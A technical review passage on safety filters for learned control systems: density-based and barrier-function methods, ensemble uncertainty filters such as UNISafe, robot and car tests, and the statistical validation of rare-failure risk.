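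The limit on G gave the highest median reward on all three tasks, both at each method's best threshold and when Kang and colleagues summed the rewards over a range of thresholds. The second comparison matters because the first uses thresholds picked after the results were known. The limits on density and disagreement came next, and the planner without a limit rarely succeeded. The paper presents these results in charts without exact figures, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

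The hopper's behavior depended heavily on the threshold. With a very permissive threshold, it exploited errors in its model and fell over. With an intermediate one, it hopped to its target. With the strictest, it stood still, because the data include stationary hoppers, so standing still is an easy way to stay close to the data.

Kang and colleagues used the failure rate as a proxy for whether a run had left the training data. Failure meant falling over or, for the patient, dangerously high or low blood glucose. They argue that this proxy is reasonable because few of the recorded states are failures.

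For the hopper and the lander, however, they also assigned a very low density by hand to the points where recorded runs ended early, below anything the flow model had assigned to the data. G was therefore trained partly to avoid failure itself. The density baseline used the flow model's own output and apparently lacked these labels, so some of G's advantage on these two tasks may come from information about failure rather than from looking ahead. The paper mentions no such labels for the glucose task, which makes it the cleaner comparison, although it has only three variables. None of the tests gave the density limit a longer planning horizon. The constructed example proves that a longer horizon can fail, but it might have worked on these tasks.

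### Familiar states can be dangerous or badly modelled

The definition of G does not refer to harm. Suppose the braking car's log comes from a crash-test track, where every drive ends at the wall. High speed close to the wall would then be among the most common situations in the log, and a low threshold on G would steer the car into that situation. The method reduces the risk of failure only to the extent that failures are rare in the data or labelled as rare.

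Engineers can add a safety margin, but they need to check it together with the density limit, because in some states one action might keep the car near its training data and another might keep it off the wall, while no action does both. If the margin at each step is the smaller of m(s) and log P(s, a) − log c, the ordinary reachability backup finds the states from which a single sequence of actions satisfies both limits.

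Density also measures accuracy only indirectly. Kang and colleagues assume for one result that errors in the predicted reward are at most proportional to 1/√P, so a quarter of the density allows twice the error. Real systems need not follow this rule. A model may predict a robot's flight well from a few examples but predict its landing badly even from thousands, because the force on the foot changes abruptly at contact.

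The proof of invariance uses only the two conditions, so E can be any number assigned to a state-action pair, including an estimate of the model's error, and need not be a density. Kang and colleagues used disagreement between models only as a one-step limit and did not test using the backup to carry it forward in time. Later methods come close to this by treating unfamiliar states as failures.

### The same data in different coordinates

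A more basic problem is that the density of a continuous state depends on the variables used to describe it, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. An invertible change of variables stretches or squeezes the space, which changes the density just as a step of the dynamics does.

Suppose the speeds in a log are spread evenly between 0 and 20, so their density is 0.05 throughout that range. An engineer who records the square of the speed instead, which is proportional to the car's kinetic energy, has the same information. But the density of the squared speed is 0.025 at speed 1 and 0.0025 at speed 10. A minimum density of 0.01 therefore permits speed 10 if the log records speed, but forbids it if the log records squared speed.

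Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak assumptions, some invertible change of variables makes the density equal everywhere, so that no point looks rarer than any other. Another can give the points almost any ranking chosen in advance. More data or a better density model would not help, because the argument already assumes a perfect model. The problem also affects the typicality test, which accepts points whose log density is close to the average instead of requiring a high density.

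The guarantee for G still holds after a change of variables, but its meaning changes, because the level set for a given c contains different states. Without a discount, switching from metres to centimetres is harmless if the threshold is a percentile of the data, because the switch adds the same constant to every E and to the threshold. With a discount, even a change of units can alter the result, because γ shrinks the constant at later steps but not at the first. The problem is worse for world models, because the encoder learns the latent variables during training and may learn different ones in a second run.

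One reply is that a learned model's accuracy also depends on the choice of variables. A network fitted to speeds and one fitted to squared speeds generalise differently, so it makes sense to measure density in the variables that the dynamics model receives. This is a substantive assumption about how the model generalises, and Le Lan and Dinh ask for such assumptions to be explicit because they doubt that density alone can identify anomalies. Another option is to divide the data density by a reference density. The stretching factor cancels, so the ratio is the same in any coordinates, but someone has to choose the reference.

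### Density models that prefer unfamiliar images

In practice the density model has errors too. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a flow model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then computed the density it assigned to pictures of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. They report density in bits per dimension, the negative log density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means a higher density.

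| Model trained on | Test images from the same collection | Images from another collection |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

Both models gave the unfamiliar images a much higher density. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of about 1.1 bits per value is about 3,300 bits per image. A density threshold that accepted the photographs would also have accepted the house numbers. Two other types of generative model showed the same effect. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give the photographs a higher density.

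Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the difference in variance between the two sets of images. In a 100-dimensional standard normal distribution, for example, almost all samples lie about 10 units from the centre, yet the density at the centre is e^50 times higher than at that distance. Data that vary less than the training set can therefore lie near the centre and receive a high density, even though the training set contains almost nothing similar.

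This is a serious problem for a planner that applies a density limit to its own predictions, because the planner may give the density model inputs unlike any in the data. Lyapunov density models are less directly exposed to it. The flow model only has to evaluate recorded pairs during training, and the planner uses G instead during operation. The main risk is then that the G network gives high values to unfamiliar actions. The conservative term is meant to prevent this but isn't guaranteed to, and G can itself be wrong when the system leaves the data. The tests had at most 15 state and action variables, so they are weak evidence of how the method would work with images.

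### Random dynamics and a follow-up from 2026

The theory assumes that a state and an action determine the next state. If chance plays a part, the same action can lead to familiar or unfamiliar states, and the backup has to combine their values. Suppose an action leads to a G of 1.79 in 99% of cases and 6.40 in the rest. The average is 1.84, so a limit of 2 permits the action, although in 1% of cases the system ends up among rare data. Using the worst case gives 6.40 and forbids the action, but if the noise is unbounded, the worst case forbids every action. Engineers could instead count a density below c as a failure and compute the probability of reaching it within H steps. This probability has a clear meaning, but they would have to recompute it for every c.

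Kang and colleagues also consider the case where the system observes only part of the state, so the same observation can be followed by different ones. Their training procedure still works, with an extra error term for this variation, but the result concerns the expected next observation, and the actual one can be less like the training data.

*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) adopts the average for random dynamics and replaces the density of the training data with an occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times a policy visits each state-action pair in a learned model. Kang and colleagues train a new network for G. Han, Kim and Lee instead start from a decision transformer, a policy trained on recorded data to predict the next action in a sequence. Its behaviour depends on the sequence it is given as a prompt.

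Before each run, the system generates five simulated trajectories from the starting state. It compares the least familiar moment in each and picks the trajectory where that moment is most familiar. A short segment leading up to that moment then serves as the prompt for five more simulated trajectories. Among these, the system chooses the one on which G most often falls or stays level from one step to the next. It uses a segment of that trajectory as the prompt for the real run, and the network's weights stay fixed throughout.

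Han and colleagues tested this on 12 simulated navigation and pushing tasks with hazards, starting from a policy that had also learned from cost data. Costs are scaled so that 1 is the permitted limit. The average cost fell from 1.18 to 0.895, while the average reward barely changed, from 0.389 to 0.392. The number of tasks where the policy exceeded the limit fell from nine to three. The cost rose on three tasks, including one where the policy was already over the limit.

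They also tested three walking robots without any cost data. The table gives the share of runs that ended early because the robot failed.

| Robot and training data | Without the selected prompt | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, expert | 5% | 3% |
| Hopper, medium quality | 100% | 100% |
| Walker, expert | 0% | 0% |
| Walker, medium quality | 54% | 46% |
| Humanoid, expert | 20% | 10% |
| Humanoid, medium quality | 97% | 87% |

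Han and colleagues attribute the gains on the hazard tasks to expert demonstrations that concentrate in safe regions, so familiar states in those tasks are mostly safe. The medium-quality hopper is the clearest case in which familiarity did not help.

Their theory does not remove this dependence on the data. It sets a minimum occupancy from the total cost limit, the highest possible cost of a step and a measure of how well the data cover good behaviour. It does not use the cost of the individual state and action, so a hazardous pair passes as easily as a harmless one that the policy visits equally often. The paper also bounds the probability of leaving the permitted set, and this bound shrinks as the system simulates more trajectories. But the bound applies to the best simulated trajectory, and the real one can differ wherever the learned model is wrong. Han and colleagues list the reliance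 on data density as a limitation and suggest adding explicit information about costs.

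## Treating unfamiliar states as failures

A Lyapunov density model keeps a system near its training data, but it needs a density for every recorded state-action pair, and density models are unreliable for images. Other methods only classify states or transitions as familiar or unfamiliar. They treat the unfamiliar ones as failures, like collisions and falls, and use a barrier function or a safety value to keep the system away from all of them. If the barrier function or safety value is correct, the system also stays out of states from which it could no longer avoid unfamiliar states or transitions.

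### A barrier learned only from safe recordings

*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) trains a barrier function B on recordings without failures or unrecoverable states. Such recordings are easier to collect than recordings of crashes, but a network trained only on safe states could return a positive number for every state. The method therefore creates stand-ins for unsafe states.

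The method first trains a behaviour-cloning model that gives a probability density over actions in each state. It then draws random actions in a recorded state, keeps those with a density below a threshold, and uses a dynamics model to predict the state each one leads to after one step. It treats these states as unsafe during training. Looking only one step ahead keeps them close to the data, which makes them more useful for learning where the familiar region ends.

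Suppose every recorded driver of the braking car brakes at d = 6 and v = 4. Holding the speed there is an unlikely action, and it leads to d = 2 and v = 4, which really is unrecoverable. But if every driver holds the speed at d = 100 and v = 4, accelerating there is equally unlikely. The method labels the resulting state, d = 95 and v = 5, as unsafe, although the car needs only 10 units to stop.

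The training loss adds up three averages, each with its own weight:

- max{0, ε₁ − B(s)} over recorded states
- max{0, ε₂ + B(s)} over the stand-ins
- max{0, ε₃ − (dB/dt + α(B))} over recorded state-action pairs

Here ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are small positive numbers. The loss has the same three penalties as Yang and Sibai's, but uses the stand-ins in place of states labelled unsafe. The last average covers every recorded action, not just those of one policy, so the filter can permit as wide a range of actions as the data support.

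Castañeda and colleagues handled image inputs with an encoder that combines the current image with the previous latent state and action. They trained it together with a decoder that reconstructs the images and a dynamics model that predicts several steps ahead. The latent dynamics are linear in the action, so a quadratic program can find the permitted action closest to the task policy's action. The whole calculation takes under 5 milliseconds.

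The filter was tested in two simulations. In one, a round robot seen from above had to reach a goal in a room with an obstacle. In the other, a car with a forward-facing camera drove along a corridor with four corners, and its task policy always drove straight ahead. The table gives the share of time spent in collision or, for the robot, outside the room.

| Filter | Navigation | Driving |
|---|---|---|
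| None | 46.7% | 81.0% |
| In-distribution barrier | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Minimum action density, best threshold | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| Maximum ensemble disagreement, best threshold | 42.9% | 78.6% |

The last two filters check only the current action. The density filter came closest to matching the barrier's results, but it changed the task policy's actions much more, even though it received the true state instead of images. Both one-step filters let the original action through if none of 200 random alternatives met their limit, which probably added to their collisions. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, but the differences between the barrier and the ensemble filter are too large to be due to chance.

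### Lowering the score of unfamiliar states

Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, start from recordings that include failures and label each state as safe or unsafe. Their conservative barrier doesn't label unfamiliar states at all. For each safe recorded state, the method draws random actions, predicts the next states s'₁, s'₂ and so on, and adds a soft maximum of their barrier values to the loss:

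τ log(exp(B(s'₁)/τ) + exp(B(s'₂)/τ) + …)

Training reduces this number by lowering B in the predicted states, and it pushes hardest where B is highest. For example, if B is 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3 in three predicted states and τ = 0.7, about 51% of the downward push falls on the highest value, 33% on the middle one and 16% on the lowest. If one of these states also appears in a safe recording, the rest of the loss can still keep B positive there.

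The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, a method for training policies on recorded data. That method also raises the values of recorded actions, but Tabbara and Sibai left this part out so that the safety labels and the barrier condition would determine B in recorded states. When they put it back, average collisions in an image-based navigation task rose from 1.3% of runs to 46.7%.

They tested the barrier in four simulated environments. In two of them, a robot steered around a circular obstacle using either its position or overhead images. The table averages results for two imitation policies, the only ones in these tasks that the paper reports both with and without a filter.

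| Filter | Collisions, positions | Goal reached, positions | Collisions, images | Goal reached, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 94.9% | 29% | 95% |
| Ordinary learned barrier | 0% | 94.5% | 11% | 73% |
| Conservative barrier | 0% | 94.1% | 0% | 90% |
| In-distribution barrier | 1.7% | 8.7% | 12% | 97% |

The paper's averages for the filters also include a controller that heads straight for the goal. Including it makes the in-distribution barrier look worse than no filter in the image task, with 34.7% collisions against 29%, although the barrier more than halved collisions for the two policies in the table. With the goal-seeking controller, the conservative barrier still had collisions in 4% of runs and reached the goal in only 58%.

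When the in-distribution barrier used positions, it almost stopped the robot from reaching its goal. Tabbara and Sibai explain that the recorded paths lay close together, so stand-ins generated from one path landed on safe states from another and received contradictory labels. Castañeda and colleagues recorded random movements and discarded runs with collisions. In their data, an action was probably rare mainly where it would have caused a collision, which suits their method much better.

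The other two environments were a hopping robot and a swimming robot with speed limits. Costs are scaled so that 1 is the permitted limit, and the averages cover five task policies.

| Filter | Swimmer cost | Swimmer reward | Hopper cost | Hopper reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Ordinary learned barrier | 2.34 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Conservative barrier | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
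| In-distribution barrier | 5.1 | 0.39 | 2.23 | 0.35 |

One of the five policies exceeded the limit on both robots even with the conservative barrier. Tabbara and Sibai also picked the best settings and training checkpoints for these results, so a user who can't tune the filter on test runs should expect worse performance.

In a further experiment, every state reached by a random action was labelled unsafe. With the smaller of two networks, the average cost rose to 6.92 for the swimmer and 1.02 for the hopper, both worse than with no filter. Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe can therefore make a system less safe if the rule is too strict, because the contradictory labels degrade the barrier.

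### A car that leaps out of the failure region

Both barrier methods use a learned dynamics model to generate unfamiliar states, so they depend on its predictions for unusual actions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* gives an example of such a prediction going badly wrong. A simulated car must avoid a circle and a rectangle, and the world model learned from images of drives that never entered the rectangle. Given a sequence of actions that steered the car into the rectangle, the model predicted that the car would suddenly reappear outside it, in a safe place.

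A latent safety filter trained on such rollouts learns to treat driving into the rectangle as harmless. Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar doesn't help, because a world model tends to turn unfamiliar inputs into familiar-looking outputs, and the state after the leap looks like many in the training data. The transition is unfamiliar, because the data contains no case where a car near the rectangle takes this action and ends up on the other side.

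The paper's method, UNISafe, therefore scores the current latent state together with the action. In a test with the same kind of car, the world model learned from 1,000 safe drives that never entered the failure region, so the filter could recognise the region only by its unfamiliarity. A density model of latent states alone led to a safety value that classified 44% of unsafe states as safe. A density model of states and actions reduced this to 12%, and UNISafe's score reduced it to 5%.

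### Separating missing data from noise

UNISafe gets its score from an ensemble, a group of five or ten networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights. Each network predicts the next latent state as a bell curve, with a mean and a spread. The networks should agree where data are plentiful, but they can disagree where there are no data to constrain their predictions.

The networks in the ensemble are separate from the world model and learn to predict its latent states after it has been trained. This takes less compute than training several complete world models, and it keeps the encoder from changing the latent states while the networks learn to predict them. But the ensemble may be uncertain about different states than the world model it is supposed to check.

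A wide spread can mean that the outcome is random even though the data are plentiful. To separate this from missing data, UNISafe uses the Jensen-Rényi divergence:

u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each predicted distribution)

H is an entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. UNISafe uses the version H = −log ∫ p(z)² dz, which has an exact formula for averages of bell curves. The first entropy includes both noise and disagreement, and subtracting the second removes the noise that each network predicts.

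Suppose two networks predict the braking car's next distance.

| Predicted means | Standard deviation of each | u |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 and 6 | 4 | 0.12 |
| 2 and 6 | 1 | 0.67 |

In the first row, both networks predict a very noisy outcome but agree about it, so u is zero. In the last row, their predictions barely overlap, and u is close to log 2 (0.69), the maximum for two networks with equal spreads. A simpler score, the variance of the means, would be the same in the last two rows.

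### Adding unfamiliarity to the safety margin

UNISafe appends u to the latent state and defines a combined margin:

min{ m(z), κ(ε − u) }

The ordinary margin m(z) comes from a failure classifier, ε is the highest acceptable disagreement, and κ is a positive scale factor. With m(z) = 3, κ = 1, ε = 0.5 and u = 0.67, the combined margin is −0.17, so the transition counts as a failure although the predicted state looks safe.

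The filter then learns a safety value from this margin with the discounted reachability backup. It should therefore intervene before a robot grips a block in a way that would leave only movements the data don't cover.

During operation, the fallback policy takes over if disagreement about the proposed action exceeds ε or the action leads to a state with a low safety value. The paper also proposes halting the robot and asking a person for help if even the fallback action is too unfamiliar. In a demonstration, the system continued working after the colour of a wooden block changed but halted when the camera image differed greatly from the training data.

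### Tests on a car, a block stack and a Jenga tower

In another car test, the world model learned from 1,000 expert drives that stayed clear of a circular obstacle and 50 random drives, some of which hit it. A latent safety filter without the uncertainty term classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. When the car started pointed at the obstacle but could still avoid it, UNISafe's fallback policy kept it safe from 82% of 181 starting states, compared with 63% for the other filter's policy. Across all recoverable starting states, however, the two did about equally well, at 97% and 98%.

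The advantage also depended on how little data there was. In this table, balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of safe and unsafe states classified correctly.

| Random drives added | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without uncertainty | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| UNISafe | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With 500 random drives, the failure region was well enough covered that modelling uncertainty added nothing.

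In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each filter was tested in 1,000 runs with the same task policy.

| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Did neither | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained only on successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
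| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe with largest predicted noise | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |
| UNISafe with density of state and action | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |

The paper reports that the standard version of UNISafe had the lowest failure rate, but the rate for the version that uses the variance of the means was two percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The clearer benefit of separating noise from missing data is that the robot finished its task more often. General pessimism was not a substitute for measuring uncertainty, since two filters that used a conservative training loss instead failed in 33% and 41% of runs.

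UNISafe also reduced failures with other task policies. A diffusion policy failed in 44% of runs on its own, 51% with the filter for known failures only, and 15% with UNISafe. When the blocks varied in size, weight and friction, these rates were 58%, 62% and 31%. Another task policy was trained with a penalty for uncertain transitions, a common approach in reinforcement learning from recorded data. It failed in 63% of runs with the standard blocks and 95% with the varied ones, and UNISafe reduced these rates to 26% and 36%. A penalty lets a policy accept more uncertainty for more reward, whereas the filter rejects any action above its limit.

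A real Franka arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The training data were 480 successful attempts, 90 collapses and 150 random movements without contact. The researchers then replayed the actions from 50 attempts that had ended in collapse. The tower fell in 8% of replays with UNISafe and 82% with the filter for known failures, even though that filter had a stricter threshold on its safety value. Because all the replayed attempts had originally failed, these figures don't measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a good one. The only evidence on that is a demonstration in which a person steered the arm and could still tilt and extract blocks freely.

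### What the three methods guarantee

Castañeda et al. and Tabbara and Sibai both acknowledge that their barrier methods do not guarantee that the system will stay safe or near its data. Like other unverified barriers, theirs can be wrong between the sampled points.

UNISafe sets the threshold ε by conformal prediction on recorded trajectories held out of training. In the simulated tests, there is at least a 95% probability that no more than 5% of the transitions in a new trajectory from the same source exceed ε. For the Jenga tower, there is at least a 90% probability that no more than 10% do. This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data, but not how often the filter misses an unfamiliar transition, because UNISafe had no labelled examples of those. It also doesn't give a probability that the robot will fail.

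Even with an exact safety value the real robot could fail, because the ensemble can accept a transition that the world model predicts wrongly.

### When every network makes the same mistake

An ensemble measures whether the training data were enough to make its networks agree. If the data are plentiful but the world has changed, the networks can agree on a wrong answer. Five networks trained on dry roads will all predict that the braking car slows from 4 to 3, even if the road is now icy.

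Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested this with a simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast in one zone as it had in the training data. UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changed when the car entered the zone, and it stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. Across the map, the score was no higher inside the zone than outside.

Their own filter uses an error that the robot can observe. At each step, it measures the difference between the latent state that the world model predicted and the one that the encoder infers from the new image. When recent errors are large, the filter considers a wider range of possible next states and uses the lowest safety value among them. In the test, the error rose sharply as the car entered the fast zone, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

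This remedy works only if there is time to react. If the braking car is at d = 6 and v = 4 when its brakes first fail, the next observation puts it at d = 2 and v = 4. The prediction error is obvious, but a collision is now unavoidable. Ensemble disagreement can give a warning before the system takes an unfamiliar action. There is reason to monitor observed error as well, because it can reveal a change that the ensemble doesn't detect.

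Tests on a real robot arm that threw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan showed the same division. Cao and Bansal replayed recorded throws with each filter. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe flagged the movement as unfamiliar and prevented many of the failures. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, about two-thirds of a second, UNISafe's score stayed low, and the best existing filter prevented only half as many failures as the new one. Cao and Bansal suggest that disagreement within the ensemble stayed low because old images still look familiar.

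*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) keeps the uncertainty term and includes it in the safety margin, because a safety policy can otherwise exploit false predictions for actions outside the data. It also trains a disturbance that shifts the predicted distribution of next states. This addresses a separate weakness of UNISafe, whose safety value averages over random outcomes rather than accounting for the worst plausible one.

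### Caution that stops the robot

Many unfamiliar actions are harmless, and a filter that forbids them all can prevent useful work. In the block test, UNISafe overrode 38% of actions, and the share of runs that ended with neither success nor failure rose from 1% to 8%. With the diffusion policy, that share rose from 4% to 28%.

Cao and Bansal found a similar drawback when a simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They created mismatches by delaying the images or changing the time step of the world model. UNISafe had the fewest failures under these conditions but often left the task unfinished. Its score repeatedly crossed the threshold, so the fallback policy kept taking over and the arm stalled in unfamiliar states from which it couldn't recover. Cao and Bansal's own filter also left more tasks unfinished than before, partly because the task policy had never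 learned to resume after an intervention. They argue that a stalled robot can still try again, whereas a toppled vase is an irreversible failure. That is a good argument for a robot arm at a table, but a car that stops on a motorway is still in danger.

The first car test, with the circular obstacle, also needed an exception, because a car that successfully avoided the obstacle could leave the mapped area and enter states that were safe but absent from the data. UNISafe used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty in those states. A robot with only images could not make that exception, so its filter might treat a successful escape as a failure.

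The encoder can cause unnecessary refusals no matter how good the measure of unfamiliarity is. Suppose it keeps the braking car's distance but discards its speed. At d = 6, holding the speed is safe if v = 2 but makes a collision unavoidable if v = 4, and the filter receives the same latent state and action in both cases. If 90 recorded cars were at the lower speed and 10 at the higher one, the filter can't refuse the 10 dangerous actions without also refusing the 90 safe ones.

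*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* measures conservatism by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells and calculating the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a dangerous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least that share of safe transitions to avoid accepting any dangerous ones in the data. A trained classifier can sometimes do better by separating safe from dangerous transitions within a cell.

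The paper compared three designs on a visual navigation task, all calibrated to the same permitted rate of missed dangers. The first added a classifier to an already trained world model, the second used the safety labels while training the world model, and the third trained a separate encoder on the safety labels alone. The separate encoder separated safe from dangerous transitions best. Its filter blocked the fewest safe actions, and the robot reached the most goals with it.

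## Testing and calibrating a long-horizon risk estimate

Safety critics, density forecasts, safety values and filters all depend on a learned model or network that may be wrong. Engineers can check the resulting risk estimates only against trajectories of the real system, and each trajectory counts as one piece of evidence, however many steps it contains.

### Counting runs without a failure

Suppose engineers run a fixed policy n times from independently drawn starting states and never see a failure. If the policy failed with probability p per run, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n, the value at which that chance falls to 5%. The engineers therefore need about 3,000 runs without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that the policy fails in at most 0.1% of runs. If one run fails, they need about 4,700 runs in total to make the same claim.

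If three runs of 1,000 steps all finish without a failure, they provide 3,000 clean steps but only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability per run is below 63%.

*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) calculates how much testing it would take to show that self-driving taxis are as safe as New York's taxis. New York's taxis drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes in 2015 that killed or seriously injured someone, or one per 134 million miles. Engineers would have to test a self-driving fleet for about 400 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe, and for 123 million miles to show it with 60% confidence. Koopman and Wagner call these figures optimistic because these distances hold only if the test miles are representative and faults are independent.

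The bound also assumes that engineers chose the policy before the test. A policy with a failure probability just above 0.1% has almost a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. If engineers test 20 such policies, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass by luck. Changing the policy after a failure restarts the count, because the earlier runs tested a different policy.

### Simulating rare failures

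Most teams can't carry out thousands of real runs, so they study rare failures in simulation. Estimating their probability by counting is slow there too. Garnier shows in *Rare event simulation* (2020) that with n runs, the relative error of an estimated probability p is about 1/√(pn). Estimating a probability of 0.01% to within about 10% therefore takes a million runs.

Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* distinguishes risk estimation from falsification, which searches for any sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail. Falsification can need far fewer runs, but it doesn't measure whether the failure it finds is a one-in-a-hundred or a one-in-a-billion event. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) covers both problems.

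Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation, then weights the runs to correct for this. For example, the car whose brakes work with probability 0.9 at each step crashes in about 0.027% of runs, or one in 3,700, when it starts at d = 20 and v = 4. If the simulation makes the brakes fail with probability 0.5 at each step, each run's weight is the product of a factor of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for every step on which the brakes fail and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for every step on which they work.

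If the brakes fail on the first four steps, a crash is certain. This happens in one simulated run in 16 instead of one in 10,000, but each such run has a weight of only 0.2^4 = 0.0016. These runs therefore contribute 0.0016/16 = 0.01% to the estimate, which is correct. The sum of the weights of all runs that crash, divided by the total number of runs, is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability.

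Long horizons make the weights very uneven. After 50 steps of this kind, the average weight is still 1, but the average squared weight is about 55 billion. A few extremely rare runs dominate the estimate, and a simulation of ordinary size will probably miss them.

In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by reweighting only the starting states. They begin with a set of starting states that a simplified model classifies as safe, then learn where failures occur in a more accurate simulation. They draw some samples from that region and the rest from the ordinary distribution. If 15% come from the failure region, no weight can exceed 1/0.85, or about 1.18.

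In one test, a car had to brake behind another. Dietrich and colleagues computed the supposedly safe set assuming the brakes could slow the car at 8 m/s², then simulated brakes limited to 3 m/s². The car collided from 0.845% of the starting states, all near the edge of the set. The gap between this figure and the upper bound from importance sampling shrank roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of samples, compared with 1/√N for counting. The faster rate can't continue indefinitely as N grows, because the samples from the ordinary distribution keep the variance above zero.

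The gain was much smaller for a quadrotor that had 12 state variables and had to stay within a range of heights. With a million samples, importance sampling gave an upper bound of 1.38% and counting gave 1.43%, while a much larger simulation estimated the true figure at about 1.37%. The learned failure region did not include some of the failures.

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes a version that saves the simulator's complete state whenever a run reaches the next level of danger, starts new runs from the saved states, and records what fraction reach the following level. The product of these fractions is the estimated failure probability, so four stages of 10% each give 0.01%. With 1,000 independent runs per stage, the standard error is about 19% of the estimate.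 Counting failures in complete runs would take about 280,000 runs to reach the same standard error.

In practice the error is larger, because runs that start from the same saved state share a history. Many systems can also fail in several separate ways, as *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) notes, and the surviving runs may all lead to the same kind of failure.

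The efficiency of splitting depends strongly on the choice of levels, according to *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026). For the braking car, levels based on the spare distance would work better than levels based on the distance to the wall. If a system has no formula like the one for spare distance, a learned safety value can define the levels. Errors in the learned value make splitting less efficient but don't bias the result, as long as the last level is the actual failure.

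Both methods estimate the probability of failure in the simulator, and the simulator's errors can distort that estimate more when failures are rare. Overestimating brake reliability as 0.95 roughly halved the estimated risk at d = 6. At d = 20, a crash requires at least four brake failures, and the same mistake cuts the estimate from 0.027% to 0.0015%, which is about 18 times too low.

### Bounding a model's error with real runs

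Conformal prediction uses a modest number of real runs to bound a model's error, and it works even if the model is poor. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, describe the standard version, which has four steps:

1. Train the model, then collect n runs that played no part in the training.
2. Give each run a score, such as the distance between the predicted and actual positions after 50 steps.
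3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted error rate.
4. Use that score as the error bound for the next run.

With n = 99 and α = 5%, the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest score. If the old runs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95 and not exceeding the bound. With fewer than 19 old runs, the position is higher than n and there is no finite bound.

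The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets engineers might have collected. About one set of 99 runs in twenty gives a bound that covers fewer than 91% of new runs. For sets of 19 runs, the figure is 85%. To be 95% confident of covering at least 95% of new runs, engineers need at least 59 runs, with the largest score as the bound. They need the same number of clean runs to show that a failure probability is at most 5%.

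### Why the steps of one run are not enough

Taking all 99 scores from the steps of a single run would require one run instead of 99, but steps within a run are not exchangeable with steps in other runs. Suppose the road is dry in 90% of runs and icy in the rest. If the 99 steps come from a dry run, the bound will be small and may fail on every icy run. Among 99 separate runs, about ten will be icy, so the 95th smallest score will probably come from one of them.

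*Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (2025) assumes only that whole runs are exchangeable. Errors within a run may depend on each other.

Safety over a horizon requires a bound that holds at every step. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) bounds each of T steps separately with an error rate of α/T, so the total error rate is at most α by the union bound. A total error rate of 5% over 50 steps allows only 0.1% per step, which requires at least 999 runs.

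Scoring each run by its largest error requires only 19 runs. A run stays within the bound at every step if and only if its largest error is within the bound, and if the runs are exchangeable, so are their largest errors. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) uses this argument to prove that the bound covers the whole trajectory.

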